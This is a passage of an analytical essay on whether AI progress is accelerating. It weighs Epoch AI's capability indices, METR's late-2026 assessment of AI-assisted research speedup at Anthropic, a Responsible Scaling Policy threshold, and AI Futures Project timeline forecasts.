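This ratio depends on an unusual definition of the frontier. The non-reasoning line runs until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and half of its ten models came out after o1-mini, which outscored four of them. Only five models held the overall lead from GPT-4 until o1-mini's release. A line through those five rises by 2.3 points a year, which would make the later rate about six times the earlier one. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4, which scored about three points above the longer line and makes progress over the next year look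 stagnant. Epoch AI's ratio is more believable than six because it uses more models, but neither is the only correct comparison.

The same data give little sign of another acceleration among public models. The reasoning frontier has followed a straight line since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in mid-September 2026 was almost exactly the value the line predicted for that week.

### Time in the lead

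Another way to look for acceleration is to measure how long each model keeps the highest score. According to the ECI scores and release dates in Epoch AI's September data, GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next 16 leaders held first place for a median of 48 days.

This striking change is weak evidence about the speed of progress. A lead ends sooner when more companies compete or when they release smaller updates more often, even if capability rises at the same rate. Some leads were also too small to be meaningful. GPT-5 Pro took first place from GPT-5 by 0.3 points, with a 90% interval almost four points wide.

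Leads have not become shorter since early 2024 either. The median was 47.5 days for the first eight leaders after GPT-4 and 48 days for the next eight, although four of the first eight came before reasoning models had taken over the frontier. Frequent releases can also distort a fitted trend, so in its April report Epoch AI repeated its tests both with a daily series that rises smoothly from one record to the next and with the main numbered releases of three companies. Its conclusions did not change.

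### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public models can't reveal an acceleration that is still inside a company. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published their findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

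The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler comparison, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did from October 2023 to October 2025. This comparison needs no fitted lines, but it depends more on the scores of the models at the start and end of each period.

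| Choice of models or method | Later slope ÷ earlier slope |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, with them | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| All developers | 1.4 |
| METR's full range of analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |

METR suggests that the figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. An industry's growth rate can also change when its leader changes. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth accelerated as Anthropic's share rose, without either company needing to grow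 faster. Progress at the capability frontier can likewise accelerate when a fast-improving company overtakes a slower one.

Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Most of the people who worked on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

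METR also gives reasons the estimate could be wrong, which appear in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the report's opening. The estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and because AECI has sometimes understated the growth in real-world impact.

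Naam argues that the gap is in the opposite direction, because the length of internal research tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark extrapolations implied. This evidence comes from another company and covers only a few months, but it's a good reason not to apply METR's factor of two to all kinds of work.

### A jump or a steeper slope

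METR calls the unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in its report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated ratio only slightly, to 1.9 from the 1.7 in the system card (technical report) for Claude Haiku 5.5. These models matter more for deciding what kind of change took place.

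In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the same rate. A single jump can easily be mistaken for a faster rate of progress. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, plus a one-time gain of 5 points in the middle of the year. A line fitted to models spread evenly over that year rises by 22.5 points, 1.5 times the underlying rate.

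After a one-off jump, later models should rise in parallel with the old trend line, whereas after a lasting acceleration they should keep pulling away from it. The unreleased models do keep pulling away, which is hard to reconcile with a jump alone. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Forecasters need to know how much of the gain came from each, because a jump brings future progress forward only once, while a steeper slope widens the lead over the old trend every month.

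By this measure, the internal models are not far ahead. dprkay notes that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates on the graph. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year, that is a lead of about three weeks. The internal models' scores may also be less reliable, since Anthropic did not run its full set of tests on Model 2.

Inconsistent dating can make steady progress look like acceleration. If an analyst dates public models by their release and internal ones by the end of training, the internal models at the end of the series appear too early relative to the rest. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year. If the last model in a one-year period is dated two months too early, the 15-point gain appears to take ten months, and the ratio of the recent rate to the earlier one rises from 1 to 1.2. A consistent series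 would use the same event for every model, such as the end of training, but outsiders rarely know that date.

### Compute and the contribution of AI

METR, which had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute in many areas of work, is confident that the company's speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. Compute growth could explain the steeper slope only if it had accelerated, because the earlier line already includes the effect of compute growing at its usual rate.

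Compute growth would also have had to accelerate enormously. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that, for frontier models in general, fivefold yearly growth in compute accounted for slightly less than half of the improvement in capability scores, and better methods and data accounted for the rest. If methods and data kept contributing at the same rate, compute would have to grow about 100-fold a year for scores to improve 1.9 times as fast. This is only a rough guide to Anthropic, but it helps explain why METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Something other than compute would have to improve much faster than before, despite diminishing returns.

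METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and guesses that the share is about 80%. If progress is now twice as fast as before, then without AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR considers the share very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Anthropic employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and seldom makes important contributions on its own.

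Staff reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regards these answers as very weak evidence because employees gave them with little thought and because individual productivity isn't the same as the pace of a whole company.

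But the two figures could both be right. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and the other half to waiting for experiments that AI doesn't speed up. The project then takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or 54%, of its former time, so it goes about 1.8 times as fast. With a 6-fold gain it would go about 1.7 times as fast, so doubling the productivity figure barely changes the project's speed. This is why a survey of this kind can't measure acceleration, although the example doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because the half-and-half split is invented.

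### The redacted evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR could disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Even the full evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

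Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This is a reasonable concern if the missing pages describe research methods. But the redactions leave the public with an index they can examine and a stronger case they have to take on trust. METR published a conclusion that Anthropic had been slower to state, which is some reason for that trust, but readers still can't repeat the calculation.

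### A safety threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

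METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

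Anthropic changed its position over the following days. In an amended filing for its stock-market listing, it said that it might soon meet the threshold. On November 9, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On November 10, another amendment to the filing said that the company had met it, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two documents can both be right, because one concerns a single model and the other the expected course of the company's research.

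A measured ratio is poorly suited to testing a threshold of exactly two. METR's interval for AECI extends well below and well above two, and many reasonable analysis choices give estimates on either side of it. The policy's wording also matters, because if progress has doubled but AI caused only 80% of the increase, AI has not doubled the pace by itself. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold therefore depends on AI's share of the increase, which METR could only guess.

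The base period matters just as much. METR compared recent progress with a period that began in March 2024, so its base already includes most of the faster growth that Epoch AI associates with reasoning models. Multiplying Epoch AI's ratio of 2.2 by METR's 1.9 would not reliably show that progress is about four times as fast as in the year after GPT-4, because the ratios come from different indices and different sets of models, and the periods overlap.

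A company could also update its base every year, as statistical agencies update their baskets. If the rate of progress doubled and stayed there, the ratio would return to 1 once the base reflected the new rate, even though models were still improving twice as fast as when the company wrote its policy. A threshold meant to limit the speed of progress therefore needs a fixed base.

Waiting for a clear measurement also delays action, because a new slope becomes visible only after several models have come out. Anthropic said in its filing that it had not always recognized accelerations promptly, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Acting on expected progress avoids this delay but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they can't see the unreleased models or internal forecasts behind it.

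## Forecasts built on the indices

A forecaster uses an index to predict when an event will happen in three steps: extending the index's past growth, deciding which level corresponds to the event, and allowing for changes in the inputs, such as chips, researchers and AI help with research. Past measurements mainly inform the first step. The other two depend heavily on judgment and can move the predicted date by years.

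### From 16 hours to a working month

In spring 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. For a model to complete half of the software tasks that take a person a working month, or 160 hours, the horizon would have to rise tenfold from 16 hours, which is 3.3 doublings. That would take 23 months at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, or 13 months at one every four months, which is closer to the recent trend.

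The table adds two longer targets and a case where the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Seven months each | Four months each | Four months, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month (160 hours) | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months | 12 months |
| Year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |
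| Century (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 95 months | 54 months | 30 months |

If the doubling time stays constant, moving the target horizon from a month to a year more than doubles the wait. The target matters less if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Starting at 4 months, the doubling times (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) never total more than 40 months, at which point the horizon would become infinite.

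Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is unsure whether AI would need an 80% time horizon of one month or 100 years to automate an AI company's coding.

The starting level is also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours, so if the horizon doubles every four months, it would reach the month-long target in 6 to 17 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% lowers the starting horizon to about 4 hours and increases the forecast time to 21 months.

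### Two simple projections and their record

In its Rosetta Stone paper, Epoch AI extended the frontier's growth of 0.55 capability units a year in a straight line. Three more years would add 1.65 units and bring the best score to about 4.4 in October 2028. To give this a concrete meaning, Epoch AI fitted a curve that converts capability C into METR's 50% horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

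Each additional 0.1 units lengthens the horizon by 45%, so a small error in the score becomes a large one in hours. Epoch AI's forecast for October 2028 is 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The formula gives about 1,900 hours for a score of 4.4, which suggests that these are calendar weeks of 168 hours and that the unrounded score is slightly higher. Seventeen calendar weeks contain as many hours as 71 forty-hour work weeks, so reading the forecast as four months of a person's work would understate it about fourfold.

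The straight-line forecast was close in its first year. Its rate of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year on the public scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At that rate, scores would rise from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 165 in mid-September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen somewhat faster, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

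The conversion into hours is harder to check. It implies a horizon of about 12 hours for a frontier model in April 2026, well inside METR's interval for Mythos Preview. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so nobody has tested the formula in the range that includes its forecast of 17 weeks.

Another projection ties the time horizon to computing power. Whitfill and colleagues found that training compute and time horizons had both grown about three- to fourfold a year. If horizons keep growing in step with compute, a slowdown in chip purchases would slow their growth too. For example, if compute growth fell from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven. At that rate, they would take almost four years to rise from 16 to 160 hours.

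So far, the projection's link between compute and time horizons has been too pessimistic. In METR's revised data, horizons have grown 6.9-fold a year since 2023, faster than Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute. The projection's main warning remains untested because the slowdown in compute growth it addresses has not happened yet.

The faster growth may also be temporary. In December 2025, Kokotajlo suspected that it came from developers scaling up reinforcement learning from a small base, which they could not continue once it took up most of their training compute. He thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. METR found no sign of one before its tasks became too short for it to tell.

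The timing of a jump is hard to predict even when the forecast gets the general direction right. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited his earlier arguments for progress so fast that the horizon might have reached eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than before but not dramatically so. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

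### The AI Futures Project's model

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The scenario was faster than its writers' median forecasts and closer to an 80th-percentile case for speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, and other team members had later dates.

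The forecasts behind it used METR's horizon, and AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced them with a more detailed calculation:

1. Relate the 80% time horizon to effective compute.
2. Guess the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. This is an AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The relation in step 1 then gives the effective compute required.
3. Project when effective compute will reach that level, given the company's chips, its researchers and the help they get from AI.
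4. Repeat the calculation with many combinations of plausible parameters to get a range of dates.

The model then goes beyond coding to "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions and experiments and learning from the results. A Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the best human researcher at this, so a company would no longer need human researchers.

The horizon can grow faster than exponentially for two reasons. AI can speed up the growth of effective compute by helping with research, and each doubling of the horizon may take a smaller increase in effective compute than the one before. The argument for the second is that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. Their horizon would then be infinite, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches.

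This argument depends on how one defines a horizon, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, and doesn't show when the curve should start to bend. Slower growth in chips and staff and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas push the curve in the opposite direction.

The shape of the curve affected the forecast date more than almost any other choice. With Kokotajlo's parameters from December 2025, the Automated Coder was forecast for around 2029 if successive doublings got easier and for 2034 if they did not, with everything else the same. Shortening the doubling time to about four months moved the 2034 date to 2030.

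### How the dates moved

The new model had a later median date than the old one. With Lifland's median parameters, the *AI 2027* model had predicted a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, in January 2027. The December model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year delay to four changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mainly for the time horizon | 1 year |
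| Smaller effect of AI help before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than predicted. The largest part came from correcting how the model treated AI's help with research. If each gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the next one harder to find, permanently doubling the pace of research speeds up growth only for a time. The old model had assumed that efficiency would keep growing twice as fast. It also contained a bug that overstated how much AI would help before it could replace human coders.

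The forecasts moved earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adopted METR's revised task collection and added new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In a simple extrapolation from an 80% horizon of about one hour, a horizon of three working years is 12.6 doublings away, which would take 69 months at the old rate. The faster rate cuts this to 50 months, and the easier target then cuts it to 44. The model's dates moved less because it includes other factors, but in both the model and the extrapolation, the doubling time matters more than a threefold change in the target.

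| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The change of milestone hides part of the latest shift, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is harder to build than an Automated Coder. As recently as August, Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

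### Replacing the horizon with uplift

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead no longer wanted to rely mainly on METR's time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they pointed out that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon. They instead gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In a simplified version of this method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

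Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date is about May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys suggest a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which moves the date to November 2027. If today's uplift is only 1.2, the upper figure from a METR study that probably underestimated uplift, the five-month doubling time gives May 2029.

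The target is easier to define than a horizon, but the starting level is harder to measure because engineers are poor judges of their own speed.

A third method used the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the methods share a model of how effective compute grows, and the same people chose the parameters. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but admit that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views.

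### Grading the scenario

The forecasters also measured progress against the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August, the group put the pace at 70% to 90%. The scenario has coding automated 21 months after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, automation would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027, while at 90% it would take 23 months and arrive in March 2027.

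The figure of about 65% is an index number with disputed weights. It came from averaging over categories of predictions. Averaging over the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The basket of predictions also changed between February and August, when the group removed old ones, such as those about benchmarks in mid-2025.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data center construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level. The forecasters replied that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. They also attributed part of the gap in uplift to a lower estimate of its starting level in the scenario. Revenue is good evidence that customers value AI, but uplift is much more closely tied to the event being forecast and deserves more weight than it would get as one category among many.

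### The revision of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic led to the largest revision. If the company's progress is twice as fast as before, and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, then AI speeds it up by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given a speedup that large by November a probability below 4%. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They compared several methods:

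| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift reported by employees, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Research speedup gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

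The February date comes from a small and unusual group of simulations. In the median simulation of this group, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. Keeping only these simulations is right if the model was sound and its central parameters were too cautious, but it could mislead if the speedup had a cause that the model leaves out. The predicted date became later when the simulations also had to match a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had been wrong.

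The 1.7 is uncertain. The ends of METR's range for the overall multiple, 1.3 and 3, imply AI speedups of 1.2 and 2.1 if AI still caused 80% of the increase. Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but other kinds of spending could still explain some of it.

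Evidence about research taste is mixed. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. This evidence gives the simulations little support, but it doesn't refute them, because an AI could match a median researcher without supplying the main idea for a new model.

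*Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. It warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. This caution seems right, since the update relies heavily on one company's recent growth and on METR's guess about AI's share of that growth.

### Do the horizons describe real work?

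OpenAI's internal data provide a test outside benchmarks. The company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that such figures discredit the extrapolated horizons. He estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is about nine minutes. A projection from ECI scores gives an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI estimate, and *AI 2027* implied a horizon more than 100 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing more slowly than either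 projection.

The usual reply is that measures can differ in level but still show the same trend. METR's task lengths are based on how long newcomers to a project take. In the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. Correcting for this would shrink a 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Messier instructions and stricter standards could account for the rest.

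If the trends do agree, even the full 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of less than two years. Naam cites a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five ECI points. By that rule, the gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, and progress is 14 points a year.

We can compare the trends by fitting METR's logistic curve to OpenAI's four success rates, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks.

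| Fitted horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as the forecasts assume, which supports the reply to Naam. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. At a doubling every 19 months, closing a 33-fold gap would take about eight years.

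The estimate for 80% is fragile because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the curve has the same slope in both months, both horizons double about every 3.5 months. But Naam also found slow growth at 80% using OpenAI's more detailed monthly data. The data therefore clearly support him on the level of performance. On the trend, they support his critics at 50% success and, less certainly, support him at 80%. His point matters for the AI Futures Model because its horizon method uses the 80% figure.

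Neither trend follows a fixed set of tasks. OpenAI found that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. If staff split their requests equally between the two, overall success would be 52%. If they shifted to 70% monitoring, it would rise to 63% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the gain. The measured gain could also understate the real improvement if researchers gave better agents harder tasks of the same length.

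The measured success rate also depends on whether tasks completed with human help count as successes. Fortune (2026) reported that in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI notes that the September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so the true success rate could be higher or lower than the charts show.

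OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from that of easier requests by keeping a sample of the March tasks and giving it to each new model, as a statistical agency prices the same basket of goods each month.
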